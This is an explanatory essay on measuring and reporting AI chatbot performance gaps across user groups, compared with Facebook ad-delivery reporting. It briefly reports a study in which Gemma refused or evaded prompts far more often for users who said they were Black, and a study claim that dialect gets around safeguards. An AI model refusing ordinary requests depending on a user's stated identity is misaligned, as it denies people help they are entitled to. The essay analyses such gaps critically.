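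In the study, Gemma evaded 630 prompts from users who said they were Black, 116 in African American Vernacular English and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. Most of the drop from 630 to 116 therefore seems to come from leaving out the statement of identity rather than from using the dialect. This would be a simpler explanation than the study's conclusion that dialect gets around a model's safeguards.

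### A test with real people

In all these experiments, the researchers or a model supplied the user's identity. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited real people instead. Each participant chatted with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4o and attempted four assigned tasks, such as returning an order. A task counted as a success only if the final order records exactly matched the correct result and the assistant had given all the required information.

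The assistant succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with American participants. The rate was 50.6% for White speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This 11.2-point gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but that comparison includes only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

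The researchers also compared participants aged 18 to 34 across countries. The success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the differences were not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence here that an overall score can hide a gap between real users, but it doesn't show why the gap arose. The score depends on the customer as well as the assistant, because a customer who forgets to mention an assigned request will fail the task even if the assistant does everything right. All participants used the same GPT-4o assistant, and newer models may do better.

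Developers often test such assistants with a second language model that simulates the customer, because it is cheaper than recruiting people. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers are a poor substitute for real ones. Changing only the model that simulated the customer moved the assistant's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks between 67.0% and 75.9%. On the tasks that people also tried, the simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

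*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) likewise found that simulated users tend to be easier for chatbots to deal with than real users, and to give more positive feedback. A developer that relied on them could overestimate how well its product works, and the error could be larger for some customers than for others.

### Users with different political views

None of these experiments compared liberal users with conservative ones, which would be the closest parallel to the Facebook study. OpenAI did break down its results by political slant, but the slant was in the wording of the prompts.

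Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier study of four models that included political affiliation among 19 identities. In that study, the researchers told the models to adopt the identities themselves, so the results can show how a model imitates a conservative but not how well it answers conservative users.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also cite research in which models repeated users' political beliefs back to them. If a model did this equally for liberals and conservatives, both groups would get equally bad answers and there would be no outcome gap. A comparison of error rates alone would miss that the two groups were getting different answers, each matching its own views.

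The method Akpinar and colleagues used would make a more direct test easy. Researchers could ask the same factual questions about crime or taxes on behalf of users who say they are liberal and users who say they are conservative, then compare the error rates.

### How large the gaps are

The gaps in the table below range from undetectable to 29 percentage points. GPT-4 had a larger gap of 62 points between English and Amharic, which fell to 23 points with GPT-4o.

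| Groups compared | Model | Gap in percentage points | Who the users were |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Yoruba, science questions | GPT-4o | 29.0 | None (test questions) |
| Educated and less educated Iranians, science questions | Claude 3 Opus | 25.5 | Invented |
| Educated and less educated Iranians, science questions | GPT-4 | 0.6 | Invented |
| Standard American and African American Vernacular English, shopping tasks | GPT-4o | 11.2 | Real people with assigned tasks |
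| Stated Black and White users, refusals | Gemma 3 12B | 7.5 | Invented |
| Best-served and worst-served of 18 developers, coding | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.3 | Invented |
| Women's and men's names, response quality | GPT-4o mini | None detected | Real prompts with invented names |

The two largest gaps in the table come from models released in 2024. When researchers asked older and newer models the same questions, the newer models usually had smaller gaps, but the gaps rarely disappeared. Models from different companies can differ widely on the same test, as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did, so a small gap in one model is weak evidence that another model's gap is small.

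None of these figures measures an outcome gap in production traffic. The names study added invented identities to real prompts, and the shopping study used real people with invented errands. The gaps in ordinary use could be smaller, because most people don't mention their education and anyone who gets a poor answer can ask again. They could also be larger, because real groups differ in many ways at once. For instance, Yoruba speakers may ask about local clinics or exam rules, which translated science tests don't cover.

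## Where the comparison with Facebook fails

Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how often ChatGPT fails different groups of users in ordinary use, just as an ordinary campaign couldn't see the political split in its Facebook audience. The similarity suggests an argument:

1. The company that holds the data publishes only totals.
2. Totals can hide gaps between groups.
3. The people affected cannot see those gaps.
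4. So the company should publish breakdowns.

The conclusion is about what a company ought to do, so it doesn't quite follow from premises that only describe facts. The argument also needs the premise that the gaps matter enough to justify the burden of reporting them, including any loss of privacy. With that premise added, it is a good argument wherever its premises are true.

| Premise | Political ads on Facebook | AI evaluations | Deployed-model outcomes |
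|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes only totals | True for political leaning | Often false | Largely true for groups of users |
| Totals can hide gaps | True | True | True |
| The people affected cannot see the gaps | True unless they run careful trials | False if the prompts are public | True |
| The gaps justify the cost of reporting | Depends on the advertiser's aim | Usually true, because the cost is low | Often true, but the cost is higher |

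For ads, the complaint about totals applies only to political leaning, and advertisers could run trials to work around it. But Ali and colleagues point out that a campaign targeting a region might reasonably expect its viewers to have the same mix of political views as the region, and would need careful research to discover that they don't.

The argument is weaker for evaluations. OpenAI broke down its political bias results by slant, and anyone can rerun Anthropic's paired prompts to get the results for each side. The argument's premises all hold only when a developer publishes a single score and keeps the prompts private.

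OpenAI published one figure for political bias in real use, and outsiders can't recalculate it by group. OpenAI might find that difficult too. Facebook had already labelled users as liberal or conservative, whereas an AI developer has the conversations but may have to guess users' politics or race, which costs money and could itself do harm.

### Who designs the test

The biggest difference between the two cases is who decides what to measure. A Facebook ad report describes the advertiser's own campaign. The advertiser writes the ad, picks the audience and sets the budget, and can change any of these and see what happens. It also has its own evidence, such as donations and visits to its website, to compare with Facebook's count of clicks.

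An AI developer that publishes an evaluation of its own product controls nearly every step. For the political bias test, OpenAI wrote the prompts, supplied the grader and decided which results to publish. This is a conflict of interest, because the company benefits from a good score and also controls how hard the test is. The conflict doesn't make the results false, and OpenAI did disclose the stronger effect of charged liberal prompts, which it could have withheld.

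Information also goes missing at a different point. Facebook's ad reports lost it by combining liberal and conservative viewers into one total. An AI developer can already break down its results by any label in its tests, such as the slant of each OpenAI prompt. Outsiders may lack results because the developer never ran a test or didn't publish what it found.

A breakdown can't fix this problem and can make it worse. Suppose a developer tests a model in 12 languages, and it scores 95% in eight of them and 70% in the other four. The average is 86.7%, which at least suggests that something is wrong. If the developer instead publishes a table of only the eight best languages, readers see 95% in every row. The table is more misleading than the average, even though every number in it is correct.

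### What developers choose to report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers and outsiders publish about bias, unequal performance and five other social effects of AI. It scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result and 3 a result with enough detail to interpret it.

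Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison favors the third parties, because the researchers found many of the third-party evaluations by searching for these topics, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. The developers' scores are low even without the comparison. On unequal performance between groups, which is close to what an outcome gap measures, Google averaged 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67.

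Reuel and colleagues also conclude that developers' reporting on bias has declined. Their quarterly averages are too erratic to show a steady fall. The average was 1.5 in early 2023, 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third. The decline is clearer for some companies, such as Meta, which reported bias results in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

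The researchers interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One, at a for-profit company, said that in the current political climate bias is "something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others gave more innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff and of reliable methods. The interviews show that some omissions are deliberate, but ten are too few to establish which reason is most common.

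Bringing in outsiders helps only if they have real control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. The evaluators must also be able to repeat the tests and continue the work over time.

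Adan and colleagues give the example of a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Swahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. A developer could similarly invite Swahili speakers to write test questions while deciding alone how to score the answers and whether to publish them.

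### Choosing which model to enter in a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, seems to reduce the conflict of interest. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into a score, giving more credit for beating a strong model than a weak one. The developer doesn't write the prompts or grade the answers, but it can still choose which model to enter.

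*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests. It found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish a score only for the version they released. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 private versions, and Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

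Testing many versions can raise the published score through luck alone. Suppose a developer enters identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,060, and each measured score has a standard error of 11 points. On average, the higher of two scores will be about 1,066, and the highest of 27 will be about 1,082.

Singh and colleagues tried this by entering two identical copies of a small model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

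LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It correctly describes the 17-point difference between the identical copies as ordinary statistical noise. If the margins of error of about 20 points are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by at least that much roughly a quarter of the time. But a developer that picks the best of several scores takes advantage of this noise.

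The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent results from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades as votes come in after release. It is probably right about the fading, because later votes don't depend on the lucky early ones.

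Testing many versions also lets a company find the one voters like best, and new votes don't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models. That is reasonable if the public gets the same version, but the ranked version of Llama 4 was an experimental one. In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the version released on Hugging Face. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

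Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had entered its own models. LMArena needs people to trust its ranking. It says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models under it.

LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. This addresses luck, but the withdrawn versions' scores stay unpublished, which was Willison's objection to LMArena's first replies. Even if Meta published a full breakdown by language for the version it chose, readers would learn nothing about the other 26.

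A broader check suggests that Llama 4 may not be typical. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities from nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for, then compared the results with estimates from ten other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers tuned their models to particular benchmarks or reported scores selectively. This is mildly reassuring about headline scores, but the check wasn't designed to detect a developer that publishes an honest overall score and omits the scores for its four worst languages.

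### Facebook also reports on itself

One objection is that this contrast makes Facebook look too good, because Facebook also publishes information about itself that outsiders can't verify. For example, through the Social Science One partnership, Facebook gave academics a huge dataset on the links people saw, clicked and shared. In September 2021, The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* reported that the data covered only about half of US users, although Facebook had said it covered everyone.

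The missing half were users with no detectable political leaning. A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* describes the omission as accidental. It also cites Gary King, the Harvard professor who co-chaired Social Science One, as saying that dozens of papers had relied on the data since February 2020.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the error in an addendum to their research note *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. In the corrected data, fake news accounted for 7% of clicks in December 2018, down from 10% in the flawed data, which had left out one group of users. If the two halves of the population clicked equally often, fake news must have made up about 4% of the missing users' clicks, because the average of 10% and 4% is 7%.

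The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so it isn't evidence that Facebook selects flattering data, but it does show how hard such data is to check. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that researchers had no independent source to compare the data with. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto of Urbino University found the problem because the data didn't match Facebook's own Widely Viewed Content Report. If Facebook had made the same mistake in both, he might not have found it.

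The objection is correct, and the important distinction is between kinds of report rather than companies. Facebook's research dataset has the same weakness as an AI developer's system card, because the company decides what goes into it and outsiders have little to compare it with. An ad report is easier to check because the advertiser sets up the campaign and can repeat it with changes.

### Audiences, preferences and access

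An evaluation set has no audience, so it can't have delivery skew. Its designers choose the mix of prompts, whereas the mix of people who see an ad has to be measured. OpenAI wrote equal numbers of prompts for each political slant, so reporting those proportions wouldn't show who uses ChatGPT.

An advertiser may also want the skew, which Ali and colleagues accept can be "unsurprising or desirable". Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to give them the wrong dosage more often than it gives it to other people. In this respect, the argument for breakdowns is stronger for AI than for ads, though users can do less with the information. A campaign can redesign its ads if it finds a skew, but a Yoruba speaker who learns that a model does worse in Yoruba can only switch languages or products and hope the developer fixes it.

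Outsiders can also test a model much more cheaply than they can test ad delivery. Rerunning Anthropic's 1,350 pairs takes 2,700 prompts and no audience of real people. But by spending roughly $13,700 on Facebook ads, the researchers got evidence of how Facebook had treated real users, and test prompts can't provide that kind of evidence about a model. The public can usually only query a model through an interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists other kinds of access that a company could give an auditor, including logs of the deployed system and tools for observing the model in production.

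### Why real use is closer to the ad case

Several of these differences shrink or disappear when the report covers production traffic. Users write the prompts for their own reasons, so the developer can't pick easy ones. The mix of groups among users is something to measure, as it is among an ad's viewers. Each failure affects a real person who can't tell whether other people got a better answer, and only the company has the full records.

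The developer still draws the sample, defines what counts as a failure and chooses the grader, as OpenAI did for its estimate of political bias in real conversations. A breakdown of production traffic would therefore remain a company's report on itself, but the company would have fewer chances to influence the result.

The closest counterpart to an advertiser is a deployer, such as a pharmacy chain that builds a model into its app. The chain pays for the service, writes the instructions, keeps its own records and can run trials. An ordinary ChatGPT user is more like someone who saw a Sanders ad, and Facebook never gave its performance reports to the people who saw the ads. If AI developers copied Facebook's reporting arrangement exactly, they would give breakdowns by group to deployers but not to most of the people who receive the answers.

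### Proposals to copy social media's transparency reports

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a different lesson from social media in *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Platforms like Facebook and YouTube regularly publish transparency reports on topics such as harmful posts and government requests to remove content, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI companies should do the same. For each kind of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm, how often users encountered it and how well its safeguards worked.

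Narayanan and Kapoor considered the need for reporting more urgent for AI than for social media. Many social media posts are public, so researchers can see some of the harm, but chatbot conversations are private. The two also argued that laboratory tests can't show what happens in real use. The reports they proposed would provide much of this missing information, including how often each harm occurs, but wouldn't break those figures down by user group.

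They expected the cost to be manageable because a company needs to examine only a small sample of conversations. For example, software could pick out medical conversations, and experts could judge the answers. This is realistic for common failures. But if a failure occurs once in 10,000 responses, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one case on average, far too few to compare groups.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, developed the idea and examined more closely what had gone wrong on social media. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports, but new voluntary reporting by the major platforms then fell steeply. The reports usefully gathered information in one place, gave it a predictable structure and sometimes explained the context. But the platforms chose what to include, so they could report mainly what made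 them look good. They also used different measures from one another, often without explaining them, and rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the figures.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed that someone other than the developer should decide what the reports contain. Every developer would answer the same 100 questions about how it built and tested the model and how people use it. A developer that declined to answer a question would keep the entry and mark it as unavailable, preferably with a reason.

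Having an outside body set the reporting categories addresses the developer's conflict of interest better than a breakdown alone. In the earlier example, the developer hid four weak languages by leaving them out of its table. If an outside body had fixed the list of 12 languages in advance, the developer would have had to publish the four scores of 70% or leave four visible blanks. The developer could still write easy questions in those languages, so the outside body would also need some say over the test.

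The EU's Digital Services Act required X, formerly Twitter, to report its content moderation staff by language. Bommasani and colleagues found that X had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English but at most two for each of seven other languages, including Dutch, Italian and Polish. A single worldwide total would have hidden this gap. Because these are staff numbers rather than outcomes, they don't show how many harmful Polish-language posts X missed.

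AI companies can't copy Facebook's report format unchanged, because people use a social network mainly on its own site but reach an AI model through many channels. Meta distributed Llama 2 through GitHub, Microsoft Azure and Hugging Face, among others, so it couldn't have reported on all of the model's use. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that when a model is free to download, the companies that host it online should report on its use.

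Later transparency efforts haven't filled the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assesses whether developers disclose how usage varies across geographies. That information would help establish the mix of groups using a model, but not whether the model fails more often in one country than in another. LawAI, a legal think tank, describes laws in California and New York that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and information about risks, and another California law that requires summaries of training data. These disclosures don't cover how well a product works for different users.

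A US law that required AI developers to report outcomes by group could also face a constitutional challenge, since courts may treat the requirement as compelled speech. The AI company xAI has already sued on constitutional grounds to block California's training data law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* defends that law.

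## Choosing the groups and finding out who belongs to them

Even if a law or an outside body required AI developers to report outcomes by group, somebody would still have to choose the groups and work out which users belong to them. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the choices involved. Its main example is face recognition, but most of its advice also applies to chatbots.

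### From harms to groups

Take the pharmacy chain that builds a model into its app. It could plan a breakdown in five steps:

1. List the ways the model could hurt someone, such as giving a wrong dose, missing a dangerous combination of medicines or refusing a harmless question.
2. Name the people who could bear each harm. They aren't always the users. If a father asks how much paracetamol to give, his daughter takes the wrong dose.
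3. Choose groups that follow from those answers, such as questions in English and in Spanish, and doses for children and for adults.
4. Choose a measure and its denominator, such as the share of dosage questions that get a wrong dose.
5. Write all this down, with the expected result, before looking at any data.

The fifth step is easy to skip. A chain that finds no gap between people over and under 65 could try a cutoff of 60, then 70, until a gap appears. It could also change the cutoff until a gap disappears, if it would prefer not to find one.

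Barocas and colleagues call an evaluation *confirmatory* if it seeks conclusive evidence about a hypothesis stated in advance, such as "Dosage questions in Spanish get more wrong answers than those in English." An *exploratory* evaluation looks for possible problems without claiming conclusive evidence of them. The researchers consider most well-known evaluations by group exploratory, because a confirmatory one must also account for everything else that affects the results.

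Suppose the model gets 2% of adult doses and 6% of children's doses wrong in both English and Spanish. If a quarter of the English questions and half of the Spanish ones are about children, the error rates are 3% in English and 4% in Spanish. Spanish speakers do get more wrong answers, so the gap belongs in the report. But improving the model's Spanish wouldn't help, because the problem is children's doses. To discover this, the chain would have to compare the languages separately for children and adults.

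Barocas and colleagues also recommend reporting on combinations of traits, since a problem can be worst for people who share two traits, as *Gender Shades* found for darker-skinned women. But each added trait multiplies the number of groups and leaves less data for each. Two languages, three age bands and two sexes make 12 groups.

### Where product teams go wrong

Madaio and colleagues studied how 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies approached this kind of planning. The teams worked on products such as chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team, and seven teams then planned an evaluation in two 90-minute workshops.

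Some teams' usual measures were poor indicators of harm. One team judged its text prediction tool by how often people accepted its suggestions, but a difference in acceptance between groups doesn't mean either group got worse suggestions. Another team built a fraud detection system that government auditors wanted to be strict and the money-transfer companies that bought it wanted to be lenient. The team let the companies choose the measure, and nobody consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag.

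Most teams had no routine way to consult the people at risk, so they relied on their own experience to choose groups. They considered how severe each harm was, but also which problems would attract bad publicity, which customers mattered most to the business and which gaps would be easy to fix. One participant brought up British English because the team could fix problems with it "pretty quickly and easily", although British English speakers are probably not the people a text prediction tool serves worst.

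Company privacy rules also kept teams from getting demographic data. Several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer theirs, but one participant noted that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

The researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so these teams may have been more interested in the subject than most. The researchers encouraged them to discuss the first workshop's topics before the second, two to six weeks later, but none did. Participants wanted their companies to issue a list of groups that every team had to consider. That would make it harder for teams to pick only the easy ones, but a list written at headquarters could miss divisions that matter elsewhere, such as caste in India.

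### Failing groups that nobody named

Any list drawn up in advance will miss some groups. The pharmacy chain might never think of people who photograph a foreign medicine label. To find such groups, it could grade a large sample of conversations, record many features of each one and have software search for combinations of features with high failure rates.

Barocas and colleagues suggest methods such as decision trees for this. A decision tree splits the data by the yes-or-no question that best separates failures from successes, then splits each part the same way. In an invented sample of 10,000 conversations, the model fails in 300, or 3%.

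| Conversations | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a photo | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| With a photo of an English label | 800 | 50 | 6% |
| With a photo of a label in another language | 200 | 70 | 35% |

The first split is on photos and the second on the label's language. Together they isolate 2% of the conversations, which contain 23% of the failures.

A tree can use only the features someone has recorded. The chain could also have software group the failed conversations by similarity of meaning, then read each group and look for a common theme. This can reveal a group that no recorded feature describes, but the chain must then count that group's successful conversations too, because 70 failures could come from 200 conversations or from 7,000.

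Both methods also produce false discoveries. Suppose ten languages, five topics and four age bands make 200 groups, with 100 conversations in each. If the model's true failure rate is 5% for every group, the highest measured rate will typically be about 12% by chance alone. Someone who published that group's rate as a finding would be reporting a problem that doesn't exist.

The remedy is to test the finding on conversations that played no part in the search. If the 12% was luck, the group's rate in those conversations will probably be close to 5%. The chain can set aside half of its sample at the start, search the other half, and then, before opening the reserved half, write down the one or two groups it wants to check. It shouldn't search the reserved half for other groups, because those conversations would then be part of the search.

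### Four ways to learn who belongs to a group

A developer can identify some groups directly from the data. The app can detect that a message is in Spanish, for example, but not whether Spanish is the writer's first language. For traits the data doesn't include, a developer has four main options.

The most direct way to find out which groups users belong to is to ask them. A developer can recruit a panel of users who agree to state their age, first language or politics and to have their conversations graded. The researchers who studied Facebook ads before the 2020 US election learned participants' party this way. Barocas and colleagues say that collecting data directly from people is the most flexible approach and makes it easiest to get consent and pay participants, but is also by far the most expensive. A panel can also be unrepresentative, since someone who discusses an illness with a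 chatbot may be less willing to join.

A *proxy label* is a guess at someone's group based on other information, such as a surname or address. Proxy labels take little effort to produce and can cover every user, but users haven't agreed to them and some will be wrong. Barocas and colleagues add that people may object to having a label imposed on them at all, and that a dataset of who belongs to which group can be harmful.

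A developer can also have a model infer users' traits from their conversations. This is more intrusive, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't put on a form, and the developer would be creating a sensitive record that may not have existed. The inference also depends on the same words that affect the quality of the answer, so its errors are especially likely to distort comparisons between groups.

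The last option is to write prompts as if they came from different users, as in the experiments with invented biographies and names. This doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy, and the labels are always right because the researcher assigns them. But the results may not hold for the real people in each group.

| Method | Privacy cost | Main threat to accuracy | Measures real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting panel | Low, if the developer protects the answers | People who join may differ from those who don't | Yes |
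| Proxy labels | Moderate, since users haven't agreed to the guess | Wrong labels usually make gaps look smaller | Yes |
| Inference from conversations | High, since it creates new sensitive data | Errors are often related to the outcome | Yes |
| Prompts written as different users | None | Invented users may not resemble real ones | No |

These methods work better together. A developer can use a small panel to find out how often proxy labels are wrong, then correct a breakdown that covers many more people.

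### How wrong labels change a gap

Suppose a model fails in 9% of conversations with conservatives and 4% of conversations with liberals, a true gap of 5 percentage points. The developer doesn't know anyone's politics, so it uses proxy labels. A share *a* of the people it labels conservative are conservative, and a share *b* of the people it labels liberal are liberal. Everyone belongs to one of the two groups and has the same number of conversations.

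If C is the true failure rate for conservatives and L the true rate for liberals, each labelled group has a mixture of the two:

rate for people labelled conservative = a × C + (1 − a) × L

rate for people labelled liberal = b × L + (1 − b) × C

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

observed gap = (a + b − 1) × (C − L)

If 80% of each labelled group really belongs to it, the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The developer would measure 8% for people labelled conservative and 5% for people labelled liberal, so the true 5-point gap would appear as 3 points. If both shares were 50%, the measured gap would be zero.

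The value of *a* can be much lower than the accuracy of the labelling method, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a group makes up 50 of every 1,000 users, and a method labels 90% of members and 90% of non-members correctly. It finds 45 of the 50 members but also wrongly labels 95 other people as members, so only 45 of the 140 people labelled as members, or 32%, belong to the group. Of the people labelled as non-members, 99% are labelled correctly. The multiplier is therefore about 0.32, and a 5-point gap appears as 1.6 points. This makes small groups the hardest to study with proxy labels, even when the labelling method is highly accurate.

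A developer that has measured *a* and *b* on a panel can correct the observed gap by dividing it by the multiplier. In the first example, this gives 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5. The division also enlarges any random error in the gap, so it can't make up for very poor labels.

The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to outcomes, so that mislabelled conservatives get bad answers as often as other conservatives, and likewise for liberals. When this is false, the observed gap can be too large. Suppose a developer labels people as non-native English speakers if their prompts contain many mistakes, and the model fails on 10% of such prompts and 2% of other prompts. If 40% of non-native speakers and 20% of native speakers write prompts with many mistakes, their true failure rates are 5.2% and 3.6%. The true gap is 1.6 points, but the developer would report 8, because it would actually be comparing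 prompts with many mistakes to other prompts.

### Why political viewpoint is hard

Political viewpoint has most of these problems. Few users state it, many would resent a company guessing it, and in some countries a leaked list of users' views could endanger dissidents. Dividing people into liberals and conservatives also leaves out moderates and fits poorly outside the United States.

Location is a weak proxy for party. If a developer labelled all its users in 60% Republican areas as Republicans and all those in 60% Democratic areas as Democrats, the measured gap between the parties would be 0.2 times the true gap, so a 5-point gap would appear as 1 point.

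Inferring users' politics from their conversations could err in the other direction. People who use emotionally charged political language would be the easiest to label, but OpenAI found that charged prompts also produce the most biased answers. An apparent gap between liberals and conservatives might then come from how strongly the labelled users wrote.

The best way to measure an outcome gap between liberals and conservatives is to use a panel of volunteers who state their own politics. For a routine report, a developer could instead group real prompts by their political slant. This method compares prompts rather than users, but the developer doesn't have to guess anyone's beliefs.

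### Summarising conversations privately

Grading real conversations has a privacy cost even when the groups are harmless, because someone or something has to read them. Anthropic described one way to reduce this cost in December 2024, when it introduced a system called Clio. It works in four steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and notes features such as its topic and language, with instructions to leave out private details.
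2. Software groups conversations with similar notes into clusters.
3. Claude writes a title and a short description for each cluster, again without private details.
4. The system discards clusters that contain too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone.

Anthropic designed Clio mainly to learn how people use Claude. With it, analysts can learn that many people ask for help with job applications, for example, without the analysts opening anyone's chat. To measure outcome gaps, a developer would also need to grade each conversation, and would then release only the failure rate for each sufficiently large group.

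The protection is incomplete, because a model still processes the private conversations and may fail to remove every detail. A minimum group size can also hide the failures that a breakdown is meant to reveal. If the minimum were 1,000 users, a language with 400 users would be left out of the report even if the model failed those users a third of the time. A developer can collect data over a longer period or combine similar groups, but combining groups may still hide the failure.

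### How Meta estimates race and adjusts delivery

Meta faced many of these problems when it built its Variance Reduction System, which makes the audience for a housing ad more closely resemble the people eligible to see it. The US Justice Department had alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on users' sex and race, and the two sides settled in June 2022. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

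*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. It begins with the *eligible audience*, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Meta aims to sample 6,000 of these people, then calculates each group's share of all the ads the sampled people saw in that period. Heavy users of Facebook therefore count for more than occasional ones.

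Users report their own gender, but Meta has to estimate race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which calculates the probability that someone belongs to each racial group from their surname and zip code. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability passes 50%. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Meta does not keep stated or estimated race in its user database.

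Meta also adds random noise to its counts of how often each group saw an ad, so that nobody can work out from the totals whether a particular person was counted. With this technique, called *differential privacy*, a true count of 212 might become 207 or 219. Noise of that size barely affects a count of 10,000 but can badly distort a count of 20, which is another disadvantage for small groups.

The system then compares each group's share of the eligible audience's ad views with its share of this ad's views. It adds up the differences, ignoring minus signs, and halves the total. Meta calls the result *variance*, though it isn't the variance of ordinary statistics. If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible audience's views, but men get 40% of the ad's views and women 60%, the variance is:

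½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%

The variance is the share of views that would have to move from women to men to restore the balance. If it is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids in later auctions to change who sees the ad. The part of the system that makes this decision uses the latest noisy measurement and a numerical profile of the viewer, but doesn't receive the viewer's race or gender. The profile must carry some information related to race and gender, or the adjustments couldn't work.

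### Meta's targets and results

The settlement requires Meta to keep variance below 5% or 10% for an agreed share of housing ads. The consulting firm Guidehouse reviews the results every four months. This table covers ads with more than 1,000 views.

| Trait and highest permitted variance | Required share of ads | September to December 2023 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
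| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 views. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly in both periods, but Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic rather than its counts. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for assigning race. It accepted the threshold because it is standard practice.

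Wrong race labels tend to make variance look smaller than it is, as they do with outcome gaps. With two groups, if Meta labelled 80% of each correctly and the errors were random, a true variance of 15% would be measured as 9% and the ad would pass. The privacy noise may have the opposite effect. According to Guidehouse's March 2024 report, Meta provided evidence that the noise raised measured variance on average.

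Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not disclose the strength of the noise in its documentation or to the reviewer. Guidehouse states that Meta's January 2023 agreement with the Justice Department defines the noise's strength, so the reviewer probably did have this information.

The March report also describes a sampling fault. In late 2023, only about 73% of Meta's samples of eligible users were as large as Meta had requested. Guidehouse estimated that the effect was too small to change whether Meta met its targets, although the margin for race at the 10% threshold was just 1.3 percentage points.

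### What outside researchers found

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran pairs of identical ads for products and services such as hair care, golf and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which they inferred would switch the system on. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, and the researchers used location to work out viewers' race, as Ali and colleagues had done for party.

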